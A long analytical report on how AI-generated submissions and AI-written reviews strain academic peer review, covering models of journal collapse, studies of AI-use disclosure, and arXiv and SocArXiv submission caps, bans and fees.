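Here N is the number of genuine papers submitted, Z is the number of poor papers that reach reviewers, and ψ is the rate at which reviewers accept poor papers divided by the rate at which they accept genuine ones. In the dilution example, reviewers accept 3% of poor papers and 30% of genuine ones, so ψ is 0.1. With 100 genuine papers and 1,000 poor ones, the formula gives the same 50%.

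Dilution turns into collapse because good authors can leave. As poor papers accumulate, acceptance means less and review takes longer, so some good authors submit elsewhere. Their departure further lowers the journal's credibility, which drives more good authors away.

Bichler and Gopal work through an example that makes the extreme assumption that reviewers accept poor papers as readily as genuine ones. Scaled up, the example has 100 genuine papers available to submit and a journal that can review 150 papers. The journal attracts 97 of the genuine papers when there are 10 poor papers in the queue, 73 when there are 40, and 29 when there are about 68. With slightly more poor papers than that, it attracts no genuine ones.

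The collapse is sudden because each remaining author was staying partly because the others were. It is also hard to reverse, since even if the poor papers later disappear, no good author wants to be the first to return to a journal that nobody trusts. A larger number of poor papers also makes the journal more vulnerable to a temporary drop in genuine ones. With 10 poor papers, the journal in the example recovers if it still has more than about one genuine paper, but with 40 it needs more than six.

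An editor who watches only the quality of published papers could miss the early stages of overload. Review delays drive away weaker genuine authors before stronger ones, so the average genuine paper may look better while the field produces fewer good papers.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, there is one journal and one alternative, and the journal cannot quickly find more reviewers. AI makes research easier to carry out and present, but not to think up or interpret. Poor papers come from separate mass producers, so the collapse result does not cover good authors who start submitting weak papers in place of their real work. The automated checks never reject a valid paper, and human reviewers catch no technical errors that the checks missed. If reviewers never accepted a poor paper, the journal would face delays but would not collapse.

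Bichler and Gopal say they are describing conditions under which a collapse could happen, not predicting that it will. Their ICLR data do not test the theory. The most plausible part seems to be the feedback between a journal's reputation and the papers it attracts, which editors have always worried about. The exact tipping point in the example is not an estimate for any real journal.

### How volume and accuracy feed on each other

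Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, describe a different feedback loop, which can occur without any junk papers. Authors have some idea of how good their papers are, and because rejection wastes their time, many don't send weaker work to the top journals. Much of the selection therefore happens before an editor sees anything.

In one model of peer review, an author submits to an elite journal if the chance of acceptance times the reward exceeds the cost of submitting. If the reward is five times the cost, authors submit when they think they have more than a one-in-five chance. When reviewing becomes less accurate, weaker papers have a better chance, so more authors submit. The journal then has to ask its best reviewers to do more or turn to less suitable ones. This makes reviewing even less accurate, which leads still more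 authors to submit.

Bergstrom and Gross's model does not include AI writing, but it can easily be added. Only the ratio of reward to cost matters, so halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the reward, and authors would then submit papers with a one-in-ten chance of acceptance. AI can reduce only part of the cost, because authors still have to wait months for a decision.

Having several journals makes the loop worse. Authors can send a rejected paper to the next journal, and when reviews are unreliable, they learn little from a rejection about whether to give up. Journals also share reviewers. Each journal gets the full benefit of a review it requests but bears only part of the harm from tiring the reviewer, so journals desk-reject fewer papers than would be best for all of them. Journals that don't pay reviewers also can't raise wages when they are short of them, as employers in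 most lines of work can.

The model treats each paper's quality as fixed, whereas Bichler and Gopal let authors choose how much work to put in. Each model therefore leaves out a response that the other includes, and the real situation could be worse than either predicts.

ICLR 2027 is a good example of one half of the loop, in which more submissions make reviewing less accurate. It is harder to tell whether less accurate reviewing then attracts more submissions, because the boom in AI research would also have increased submissions to ICLR.

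### Reviewers who use AI without being asked

An overloaded reviewer can ask an LLM to write the report. The best-known estimate, from Pangram, is that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 in full. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that more than half showed some sign of AI, while a similar test of the 2022 conference found almost none.

Pangram sells the detector, and in a separate test its tool wrongly marked as fully AI-generated about 3% of human reviews that AI had only polished. But even if all the other reviewers had polished their reports this way, the true figure would still be about 19%. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) reports that another detector, GPTZero, flagged 17% of the reviews for ICLR 2024. GPTZero flagged only 1–2% in each year from 2018 to 2022, so false alarms explain little of the rise.

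At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of reviews now involve some AI. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI text focused more on theory and less on data, and were much harder to read. This shift is unfortunate because research agents often make mistakes in the data. A reviewer who focused on the theory of sleep and blood pressure would not notice that the agent had read "don't know" as 99 hours of sleep.

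AI reviews had no detectable effect on the journal's decisions, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Gartenberg and colleagues think that editors are probably ignoring these reviews and relying on their own judgement or on the other reviewers. If so, the journal has invited a reviewer and waited weeks for a report that nobody uses. By contrast, *The AI Review Lottery* found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance.

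Reviews of the same paper have also become more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* found that the overlap between different reviewers' criticisms of one ICLR paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. When two reviewers raise the same objection, an editor normally treats it as two independent opinions, but if both reviewers asked similar models, it is effectively one.

Some of the decline in reviewing has causes other than AI. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) used an AI judge to score the reasoning in ICLR reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in 2022, 2.91 in 2023 and 2.80 in 2025. GPTZero flagged less than 1% of the 2023 reviews, so AI can hardly explain the drop from 2022 to 2023, about half the total. Reviewers may have had too much to do.

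Banning AI does not solve the shortage either. *AI's latest casualty* reports that the machine-learning conference ICML rejected about 500 submissions in 2026 because reviewers linked to them had broken a ban on using AI. If more than half of a reviewer's reports appeared to be AI-generated, the conference deleted all of that reviewer's reports. This is a fair penalty for breaking an explicit rule, but it left the conference with fewer reviews. Reviews that a venue commissions from AI are a separate matter, because the editor knows that AI wrote them.

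### Who loses most

People who mass-produce weak papers lose very little when those papers are rejected. If reviewers accept 3% of poor papers, someone who submits 33 can expect about one acceptance, and the rejected papers took hardly any work to produce. Editors and reviewers do most of the work on these submissions. Bergstrom and Gross note that a fairly small group of researchers already does most of the reviewing, and conscientious people are the least likely to hand the job to a chatbot.

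Researchers who write good papers are worse off when chance plays a larger part in decisions, and some withdraw them too early. Authors withdrew a quarter of the papers that ICLR reviewed for 2025, mostly ones with low scores. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that about 256 of the withdrawn papers were in the top quarter by quality, assuming that authors decided whether to withdraw based on review scores alone.

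Newcomers and researchers working in a second language are especially vulnerable when peer review is overloaded. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, even after allowing for AI use and readability. The gap may reflect differences in topic or theory as well as language. An editor who no longer trusts good prose might rely instead on familiar names and institutions, which these authors often lack. If reviewers treat polished prose as a warning sign, they will also penalise people who used an LLM only to correct their English.

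Early-career researchers who write one or two careful papers a year probably lose the most. A senior author with twenty submissions can expect good and bad luck with reviewers to even out, but a postdoctoral researcher whose best paper is rejected through bad luck may have no job by the time another journal accepts it.

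## What disclosure rules require and whether they work

Editors usually cannot tell from a manuscript how its authors used AI, so most leading journals ask authors to disclose it. The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) introduced such a rule in 2025. Reiter and Berinsky (2025) explain in *AJPS AI Policy* that the lack of reliable detection tools was one reason to rely on authors instead of trying to police them. A good AI-use statement shows an editor which parts of the work need checking. The rules differ on who must write a statement, and many give little guidance on what it should include.

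### What the rules ask for

ICMJE gave AI its own section in its recommendations for medical journals in January 2026. The section covers editors and reviewers as well as authors, according to The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, the publisher Longwoods' adaptation of ICMJE's rule, requires authors to disclose whether they used AI to produce the work and to describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. COPE's *Authorship and AI tools* calls for the description in the methods section or a similar one, and covers images and data analysis as well as writing.

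Publishers set their own disclosure rules. Yan and colleagues report that Wiley requires disclosure when AI substantially edits, develops or translates any part of a manuscript, but exempts basic spelling and grammar help. Elsevier wants authors to describe AI used in the research separately, in the methods section. The medical journal *JAMA* asks for more detail than most, including the tool, its version and developer, the date, the purpose and the content affected. It also bans using AI to draft opinion articles, letters and replies to reviewers. Springer Nature exempts AI copy editing, according to Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing*.

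The American Journal of Political Science (AJPS) had a stricter rule by April 2026. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) required authors to disclose any AI tool they had used for the research or the manuscript, both in the paper and in a questionnaire at submission. Four months later the journal replaced the rule again, and its *Revised AJPS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy for Authors and Reviewers* (2026) explains that the technology and the norms for using it are both changing rapidly.

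The 2026 policies of ICLR, the machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose any use of an LLM. For 2027, every paper must have an AI-use section, which does not count towards the page limit, and authors give some of the same information in the submission form. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to declare AI use for twelve tasks, including proposing hypotheses, implementing methods and interpreting results. It only recommends declaring AI use for others, such as editing for readability.

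These differences matter even for the simplest version of the sleep paper, in which the researcher asked an LLM to smooth her prose.

| Rule | What authors must declare | Does polishing the prose count? |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any AI used to produce the work | Yes |
| COPE | AI used for writing, images, or collecting and analysing data | Yes |
| Wiley | AI that substantially edits, develops or translates any part | Only beyond basic spelling and grammar |
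| Springer Nature | Generative AI work other than copy editing | No |
| AJPS, April 2026 | Any AI used for the research or manuscript | Yes |
| ICLR 2027 | Twelve listed tasks | Recommended, not required |

A list of tasks can also be ambiguous. ICLR requires authors to declare that AI implemented their methods, but only recommends declaring that it created or edited software code. In the supervised sleep paper, the agent wrote the analysis, which fits both categories. A cautious author would declare this work, but another could call it code editing and leave it undeclared.

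The duty to disclose AI use is clearer than the consequences of disclosing it falsely. Under ICLR's 2027 policy, a substantial falsehood or plagiarism that an LLM introduces into a paper violates the conference's code of ethics and may lead to desk rejection. Neither the policy nor ICLR's author guidelines set a specific penalty for omitting or falsifying the AI-use section, though a false one could presumably count as misrepresentation. COPE's retraction guidelines let editors consider retracting a paper over undisclosed AI use. Under one journal policy, reproduced on the website *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading*, the journal may do so and may also ask authors for their prompts.

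### How many authors disclose

The largest test of these rules, by He and Bu, appeared in *PNAS* in 2026. They checked 5,114 leading journals for an AI policy in January 2025 and found that about 70% had one. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing and two allowed it without disclosure. They estimated that the amount of AI text in papers grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy between 2023 and mid-2025.

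This does not show that disclosure rules failed. Nearly all of them permit AI writing, so a journal whose authors all complied could publish as much AI text as any other. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so a journal that introduced a rule in December 2024 would count as having one even for papers from 2023. They acknowledge this problem, and the delay between a new rule and the first papers submitted under it.

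Among 75,172 papers published since 2023, the researchers found 76 (about 0.1%) whose authors disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% by early 2025. They estimate that by then there were about 40 papers with signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

The ratio of 40 to 1 is rough, partly because it compares an estimated proportion of AI content with a count of papers. He and Bu report disclosures from the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they may have missed some placed elsewhere. They also could not see cover letters or submission forms. Some authors who disclosed nothing had broken no rule, because their journal exempted help with grammar. But even if the ratio were four times too high, there would still be ten users for every one who disclosed it.

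Two-thirds of the 76 papers with disclosures appeared in journals with AI policies, and 70% of the journals had such a policy. If the policies had prompted many authors to disclose, journals with policies should have had a larger share of the disclosures. However, 76 papers is a small sample, and those journals' share of all the papers searched may have been higher or lower than 70%.

Asking every author directly seems to produce more disclosures. The JAMA Network began requiring disclosure in August 2023, and the BMJ Group added mandatory questions about AI in April 2024. Two studies of submissions to their journals found disclosure rates between 3.3% and 5.7% (MedPage Today, 2026). Perlis, who worked on the JAMA study, called AI use "absolutely underreported". In a survey cited in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), 62% of researchers said they had used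 AI at some point in their research and publishing. That figure includes anyone who has ever used AI, so the share of papers involving AI could be lower.

Disclosure is much more common in computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found statements in 12,577 of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 (64%) and in 40% of those accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. Computer scientists know the tools well and may feel less embarrassed about using them. ICLR also encouraged authors to put the statement in a separate section. The papers are newer than most of those He and Bu searched, so it is hard to say how much the rule contributed to the higher rate.

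Many of the ICLR statements contained little information. While 96.5% mentioned editing the text, only 16.1% mentioned code and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Mohapatra and Pruthi also found an identical statement in 95 submissions that did not share authors. It says that an LLM improved the language and had no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. That may well be true of some of these papers, but an editor learns very little from a copied statement.

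Authors may be disclosing more under the 2027 rule. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read 160 statements from randomly drawn ICLR 2027 submissions. In 61, authors reported using AI only for writing and similar tasks, such as literature searches. In another 37 they reported help with code, in 37 help with the research itself, such as its design or interpretation, and in 24 AI doing research work largely on its own. In about six in ten statements, authors therefore disclosed more than writing help. AI use also grew during the year, and the two teams sorted the statements differently, so not all of the change is due to the rule.

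### Why authors say nothing

Some authors do not know which uses of AI they must disclose. Lingard, Driessen and Oswald (2025) found that editors of medical and health education journals agreed on the basics but were also unsure when disclosure was necessary and how much detail was enough. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 computer science conferences had disclosure rules, most of them closely based on the policies of four large professional societies. None of those four policies specified what details a disclosure statement should contain.

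Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while writing or editing code averaged 2.96 and finding literature 2.46. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work and the author checked it only loosely, and fell by a similar amount when the author stayed closely involved. Researchers evidently care how much control the author kept, which a list of tasks does not capture. The respondents were volunteers, so they may have had stronger views than most.

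Authors may also forget what AI did. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, interviewed a professor who said it "would never cross my mind" to declare help with language, but then remembered asking AI for paper titles. The paper also cites an experiment in which people who had worked with AI often misremembered a week later whether an idea was theirs or the AI's. At the editors' panel that Yan and colleagues describe, an audience member had consulted many models in about a hundred exchanges and could no longer reconstruct them. One editor advised just reporting that. Another wanted details of tools, dates and prompts so that others could evaluate and reproduce the work.

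Other authors know what they did but fear that disclosing it will count against them. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found that people place less trust in those who disclose AI use. If editors and reviewers react the same way, a disclosure rule puts honest authors at a disadvantage to those who stay silent.

The evidence about papers is less discouraging. In a study described by Leysen and colleagues, machine-learning experts rated abstracts written by people, edited by an LLM, or generated by an LLM. Experts who knew how each abstract was produced rated all three kinds higher than those who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often. But Leysen and colleagues know of no study testing whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper.

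### An experiment with AI reviewers

Leysen and colleagues ran that test on AI reviewers, using 150 ICLR 2027 submissions in which they replaced only the text of the AI-use section. Some versions reported no AI use, while others reported help with writing, code or research. Others said that a research agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review, or that AI had done everything. Six AI systems rated the papers from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews.

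Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any system's ratings. The average changes ranged from a drop of 0.07 points to a rise of 0.13, and no confidence interval included a drop of more than 0.21. When the disclosure statement said that an AI agent had run the experiments, three of the six systems gave significantly lower ratings, by up to 0.48 points. When it said that AI had done everything, all six gave lower ratings, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points.

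To test whether such a drop would change decisions, the researchers simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer ranks all the papers and the top 27.4% are accepted. They then changed one accepted paper's disclosure statement from no AI use to agent use. For the systems with a significant penalty, this led to rejection 8 to 18 percentage points more often than reviewing the paper again with its statement unchanged. The difference reached 77 points in a hypothetical version that used one system's much finer scores, because many accepted papers then scored just above the cut-off and a small drop was enough to reject them.

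This study is preliminary and tested only one wording for most levels of AI use. Among the statements that disclosed AI use, only the one saying AI had done everything lacked a promise that the authors took responsibility, which may explain part of the penalty. Real conferences combine several reviews and a human decision.

The AI reviewers lowered their ratings without checking the code or data, even though the paper was identical except for the statement. A reviewer might reasonably doubt experiments that an agent ran, given how the agents performed in the shadow evaluations, but Leysen and colleagues argue that doubt should lead to closer scrutiny of the work. They suggest that venues consider hiding the statement from AI reviewers. Hiding it from everyone would waste useful information, because an editor could use it to decide which papers need someone to check the code.

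### When editors do not enforce the rule

In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* (2026), Kevin Munger, a social scientist and journal editor, reports receiving three papers to review in two months that seemed largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required an AI-use statement, but the authors had either left it out or understated what AI had done. Munger wrote to the editors about each paper, and they declined to act every time. Some said their publisher had ruled out formal enforcement.

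Munger judged the papers by eye, so some authors may have been telling the truth, and three cases cannot show how common the problem is. But a journal can see whether a required statement is missing without detecting AI-written text. A journal that accepts a paper without the statement signals to other authors that the rule is optional.

An author's incentive to conceal agent use depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that disclosing agent use gives an otherwise acceptable paper a 15% chance of rejection, which is within the range of Leysen and colleagues' simulation. If the only penalty for concealment is also rejection, the author does better by concealing whenever the chance of getting caught is below 15%. If the penalty is as bad as three rejections, that threshold falls to 5%. For Munger's three papers, the chance of any penalty was apparently close to zero. A journal can therefore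 encourage honesty by catching more false statements, penalising them more heavily or making disclosure less harmful to authors.

### What an adequate rule has to cover

A complete disclosure rule would specify:

- the tasks that authors must declare, including analyses the AI tried and the paper leaves out;
- the system and version used, with approximate dates;
- who checked each part of the AI's work, and how;
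- the records authors must keep, such as code, logs and the main prompts;
- a threshold below which authors need not declare anything;
- what reviewers and editors must declare about their own AI use;
- how the venue will verify statements;
- the sanctions for a missing or false statement, with a right of appeal;
- how the venue will protect authors who honestly disclose a permitted use.

Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that venues set the threshold by surveying their own researchers. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that average at least 3.5, recommended from 2.5 to 3.5, and optional below that. ICLR's 2027 template closely resembles the one they propose, but the conference's mandatory list is longer and includes translation. Requiring authors to declare translation can reveal that they are not native English speakers. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help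 from reviewers until they have finished their reviews.

A common standard would spare authors from learning a new rule for each journal. The publishers' association STM is developing one with COPE and two international science bodies, as it announced in *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research*. According to a consultation document from the International Science Council (2026), the standard is meant to cover all kinds of AI tools and agents, and every task that might influence a study's results, interpretation or reporting.

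The rules for reviewers are sometimes stricter than those for authors. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use an LLM to write or edit any part of a report to also submit their original assessment, written without AI, and their exchanges with the model. If the original assessment and the final report differ substantially, ICLR may desk-reject all of the reviewer's own papers. ICLR does not ask authors for anything comparable, although an editor would often learn more from a research agent's log than from a reviewer's first draft.

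Editors cannot verify every disclosure statement, but they can ask a random sample of authors for their records. If a journal sampled one paper in twenty, it would catch at most 5% of false statements, and probably fewer because some would pass the check. At that rate, the penalty would have to be much worse than rejection to deter false statements. Detectors are not enough on their own, because they examine prose and miss an agent that only ran the analysis.

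The most common gap in current disclosure rules is protection for honest authors. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* points out that reviewers get no guidance on how to interpret an author's disclosure statement. A journal could tell reviewers not to lower a paper's score merely because the author used AI in a permitted way. It could also accept the statement as evidence in the author's favour if a detector later flagged the paper for something the author had declared.

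### Writing a useful statement

Ahmetoglu and colleagues developed DAISY, an online form that turns authors' answers into a disclosure statement. It asks how much AI contributed to each of six activities, including ideas, code, analysis and writing, and has space for notes on what the AI did and where. It also asks which tools and versions authors used, what data they gave them and how people reviewed the results. The researchers estimate that the form takes five to ten minutes to complete.

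In a study of the DAISY disclosure form, 31 academics first wrote a statement about AI use in one of their own papers unaided, then used the form to generate another. The researchers checked each statement for six details: the tool, its version, where in the paper the author had used it, the purpose, the extent and who was responsible. The unaided statements included an average of 1.9 of these details, compared with 4.4 in the statements generated with DAISY. The share of statements that included where in the paper AI had contributed rose from 16% to 81%.

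One participant's unaided statement mentioned only grammar edits with ChatGPT. After using the form, they reported that ChatGPT had also drafted or rewritten some text and generated or revised several figures or tables. Participants were not significantly less comfortable with the fuller statements, and about half preferred the version that DAISY drafted and they edited.

Everyone used the DAISY form second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The form also asks for most of the details that the researchers looked for when scoring the statements. Nobody checked whether the statements were true. The form helps people remember how they used AI, but it doesn't make that use harder to hide.

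For the supervised sleep paper, a weak statement might read:

> The author used AI tools to help prepare this manuscript, reviewed their output and takes full responsibility for the content.

This is true, but it would be equally true if the LLM had only corrected her English. An editor who read it would have no reason to look at the code. A strong statement would be longer:

> I chose the research question and decided which participants to exclude before using AI. A research agent (ExampleAgent 3.2, used 4–6 May 2026) then wrote and ran the analysis code. I read all of the code and found that it treated 99, which the survey used for "don't know", as 99 hours of sleep. I corrected the error, reran the analysis and used only the new results. The agent tested no links other than the one reported here. I wrote the text without AI. Nobody else has checked the code. Both versions of the code,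 the agent's log and my instructions are in the paper's online archive.

With this version of the disclosure, an editor can ask a statistician to look at the code, and a reader can check the log to see whether the agent tested anything else. The author also admits a weakness, which authors will do only if the journal does not punish them for it.

In an equally honest statement for the one-prompt paper, the author would have to admit to having only skimmed the abstract. Having to write that might persuade some people to check the paper first. Perlis similarly argues that disclosure makes authors consider, at least briefly, that they are responsible for the content.

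### What a statement cannot do

A paper can disclose its use of AI truthfully and still be poor. An editor on the panel that Yan and colleagues describe received a manuscript whose authors openly said that AI had produced the design and the simulation. It looked complete but lacked depth. Even with the sleep paper's strong disclosure statement, someone still has to decide whether the analysis is right.

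Disclosure does not reduce the number of papers either. A statement takes five or ten minutes to write, far less time than reviewing a paper, and an LLM can draft it along with the rest of the paper. Someone who submits a hundred machine-written papers a year can attach an honest statement to each one. ICLR made its AI-use section mandatory for 2027, and the number of papers it had to review still more than doubled.

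## Caps, fees and bans on submissions

A venue that wants fewer papers can restrict which kinds it accepts, restrict who may submit, limit how many papers each person sends, or charge for submissions. None of these measures requires the venue to determine whether AI wrote a paper, but they stop good papers as well as bad ones. A ban for careless use of AI spares careful authors, but someone has to prove the carelessness. arXiv introduced three limits and one such ban between October 2025 and October 2026.

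### Surveys, newcomers and careless authors

arXiv started with two kinds of computer science paper, surveys of earlier research and position papers. Neither needs new results, so an LLM can produce one easily. arXiv was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, and it described many as "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to 404 Media. Under the rule announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), a journal or conference must have reviewed and accepted such a paper before arXiv's computer science section will consider it. arXiv said it was only enforcing an old rule, since it had never officially accepted these papers and moderators had let in good ones at their discretion.

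The AI researcher Stephen Casper objected that this would harm early-career authors. A survey needs no laboratory or computing budget, so a doctoral student can write one before she has results of her own. According to The Decoder, arXiv says that ordinary research papers, including those on technology's effects on society, are unaffected. But a student whose first paper is a survey may have to wait months for a journal. She may be able to post it elsewhere. Stanford Libraries, for example, told the university's authors that its repository would take such papers and immediately give them a permanent identifier. Students at universities without such a repository have fewer choices.

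Until January 2026, a university email address was enough for a first submission to arXiv. Newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, which is much harder to get for someone working alone than for a student whose supervisor posts there. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher says they disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and that arXiv replied "we cannot make exceptions". The letter proposes a provisional route in which arXiv staff would review a newcomer's paper. That would be fairer, but it would bring back some of the work that endorsement saves.

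arXiv's ban, which came in May, applies to authors who submit AI output without checking it. Writing with AI is still allowed. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check" what the LLM had produced, according to 404 Media. His examples were invented references and leftover remarks from the LLM, such as a note telling the author to fill in a table with the real numbers. Moderators must verify the evidence, according to TechSpot, and a section chair must confirm the decision, according to The Next Web. Authors can appeal, for example if they never used AI and copied an invented reference from Google Scholar.

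An author banned from arXiv cannot post for a year, and after that may post only papers that a reputable venue has already accepted. According to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, however, arXiv imposes the second condition only in some cases and usually lifts it after three accepted papers (CERN Courier, 2026). All co-authors normally share responsibility, unless someone added their names without consent. If one member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper, arXiv leaves the collaboration to find and punish that person, though arXiv may also suspend them.

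Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban widely. Thousands of papers with invented references may reach arXiv each year, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. Richardson says in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that if arXiv punishes only a few authors, the others have little reason to check their references. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes the ban because academic publishing has many rules and few ways to enforce them. She expects it to affect paper mills more than legitimate authors.

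Patchy enforcement can still deter people who post a lot. Suppose arXiv catches one careless paper in twenty and bans its author. Somebody who posts one careless paper has a 5% chance of a ban, while somebody who posts 24 in a year has a 71% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>24</sup>), if each paper is equally likely to be caught. Richardson's objection is therefore more convincing for occasional offenders than for prolific ones. Authors can avoid the ban by deleting the chatbot's remarks and running a reference checker before they submit, even if they invented the results.

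### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month across all subjects. No one may have more than three active submissions at once, a limit that dates from 2024, as theHigherGeometer notes. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, since moderators have to deal with them too, but papers that authors withdraw before announcement do not. Each paper counts only towards the limit of the person who submits it, not those of the co-authors. New versions of an existing paper have a separate limit.

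Moderators could already restrict individual authors at their own discretion. Dietterich said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up far more than their share of moderators' time. This could delay other people's papers for days or weeks. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools, and reports that September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

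Avasthi objects that arXiv has made the pace of science depend on how much time its volunteers can spare. Researchers who use agents well will reach the limit first, and a moderator's mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi argues that if a few authors cause the trouble, arXiv should restrict those authors.

For most honest authors the delay is short. A laboratory with three finished papers can post them all in one month if two co-authors split the submissions, and a student with five thesis chapters would finish in the third month. Overloaded volunteer moderators were already delaying other people's papers before the cap. Avasthi's objection is stronger for anyone who produces sound results in bulk. One account would need thirty years to post OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts. arXiv could partly address this objection by raising the limit for authors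 whose earlier papers have passed moderation without trouble.

Avasthi would rather have arXiv fast-track papers that link their claims to data, code and version histories, and have software check whether the statistics can be recomputed. This would catch some empty papers but not badly designed experiments, and it would take time to build. Sigurðsson says possible tools exist, and the difficulty is testing and deploying them before AI systems and their users change.

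Co-authors can also get round the cap by taking turns to submit, so five people can send ten papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and Avasthi points out that a paper mill could do it just as easily. The earlier measures make this somewhat harder, since each new submitter needs an endorsement and risks a ban. arXiv could prevent it by counting each paper towards every author's cap, but then a physicist named on all of a collaboration's papers would use up her allowance on work that other people submitted.

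arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the cap, as Times Higher Education reported. That was 4.4% more than in September. Submissions had been growing by about 40% a year, or 2.8% a month, so some increase was likely anyway, and a single month can easily be a percentage point or two above the trend. Nobody can observe how many papers would have arrived without the cap. The total also includes papers from the many people who never send more than two a month, and the cap cannot affect those.

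A hypothetical example shows roughly what a cap could achieve. Suppose 1,000 people submit papers in a month, of whom 950 send one and 50 send five, for a total of 1,200. If everyone obeys a cap of two, the total falls to 1,050, a cut of 12.5%. If submissions from people below the limit grew by 2.8% a month, the total would return to 1,200 in about five months.

The cap is meant to protect moderators' time, so it can be worth having even if total submissions keep rising. If Dietterich is right about the quality of the most prolific authors' papers, removing 150 of those papers may save more time than removing 150 typical ones. The waiting time for a sound paper would be a better test of the policy than the monthly total.

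### SocArXiv's identity check and its pause

SocArXiv, the social science server, was receiving a record number of papers in 2025 and had no software for recognising machine-written ones. It began requiring submitters to have a public ORCID record under the name on the paper. It did not ask for confirmation from an employer, so the check proves little about a submitter's identity, but it adds a step for anyone who wants to send papers under many names. SocArXiv also stopped taking papers in the arts and humanities, where it had no expert moderators and received a lot of junk.

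In November 2025, SocArXiv paused submissions about AI. Cohen (2026), the server's director, writes that for about three months it turned away papers that tested or proposed AI models or offered theories about AI's future. Moderators considered empirical research on AI in society case by case, and made an exception for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted. Moderators can apply a rule like this quickly, after reading only the abstract. But the rule excluded careful studies of AI models along with careless ones, so it was easier to justify for three months than as a permanent policy.

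SocArXiv used the time to write its *AI Policy* (2026). Authors may use AI for translation, copy-editing and data analysis if they disclose it. They may not use an LLM's text verbatim, or submit a paper to which people contributed only the prompts. SocArXiv bans authors for fraud, plagiarism, misrepresentation or repeated violations, and lets moderators put a doubtful paper on hold while they review ones that "look more human-generated". These holds save moderators time, but an honest author who writes in a second language may wait longer because her prose resembles an LLM's. SocArXiv also expects that LLMs will be trained on its rules and then produce papers that comply with the rules' wording.

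SocArXiv accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than in 2024, and Cohen reports that it also rejected a much larger share of submissions than before. The pause covered only the last weeks of 2025, so it is hard to tell from these figures whether the pause worked.

### What a fee costs each author

When submitting is free, somebody else pays for handling the papers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Manuscript submissions are up, that's good, right?* (2025) describes a scenario in which extra submissions add $100 million to the cost of peer review, which publishers would have to recover through subscriptions or charges on accepted papers. It also explains that publishers might resist any remedy because some count submissions as a measure of success, so even a simple automated check on manuscripts seems risky to them if it might deter authors.

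*Peer Review 2027* suggests submission fees as a deliberate obstacle, and notes that some journals already charge them. If a journal charged $50, someone who submitted 100 papers would pay $5,000, and a student who submitted one would pay $50. If reviewers accepted 3% of poor papers and 30% of sound ones, as in the earlier dilution example, a mass producer of poor papers would pay about $1,670 in fees per acceptance, ten times the roughly $170 for sound papers.

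The student may still be worse off. The mass producer can pass the cost on to customers, or recover it from an employer who pays a bonus for each publication. A student without a grant pays the fee herself, and if three journals reject her paper before a fourth accepts it, she pays $200. The fee might deter her from submitting a good paper but fail to deter a paper mill from submitting bad ones in bulk. *The Price of Submission* (2026) cites earlier research on the "marginalizing effect" of such fees in accounting and finance.

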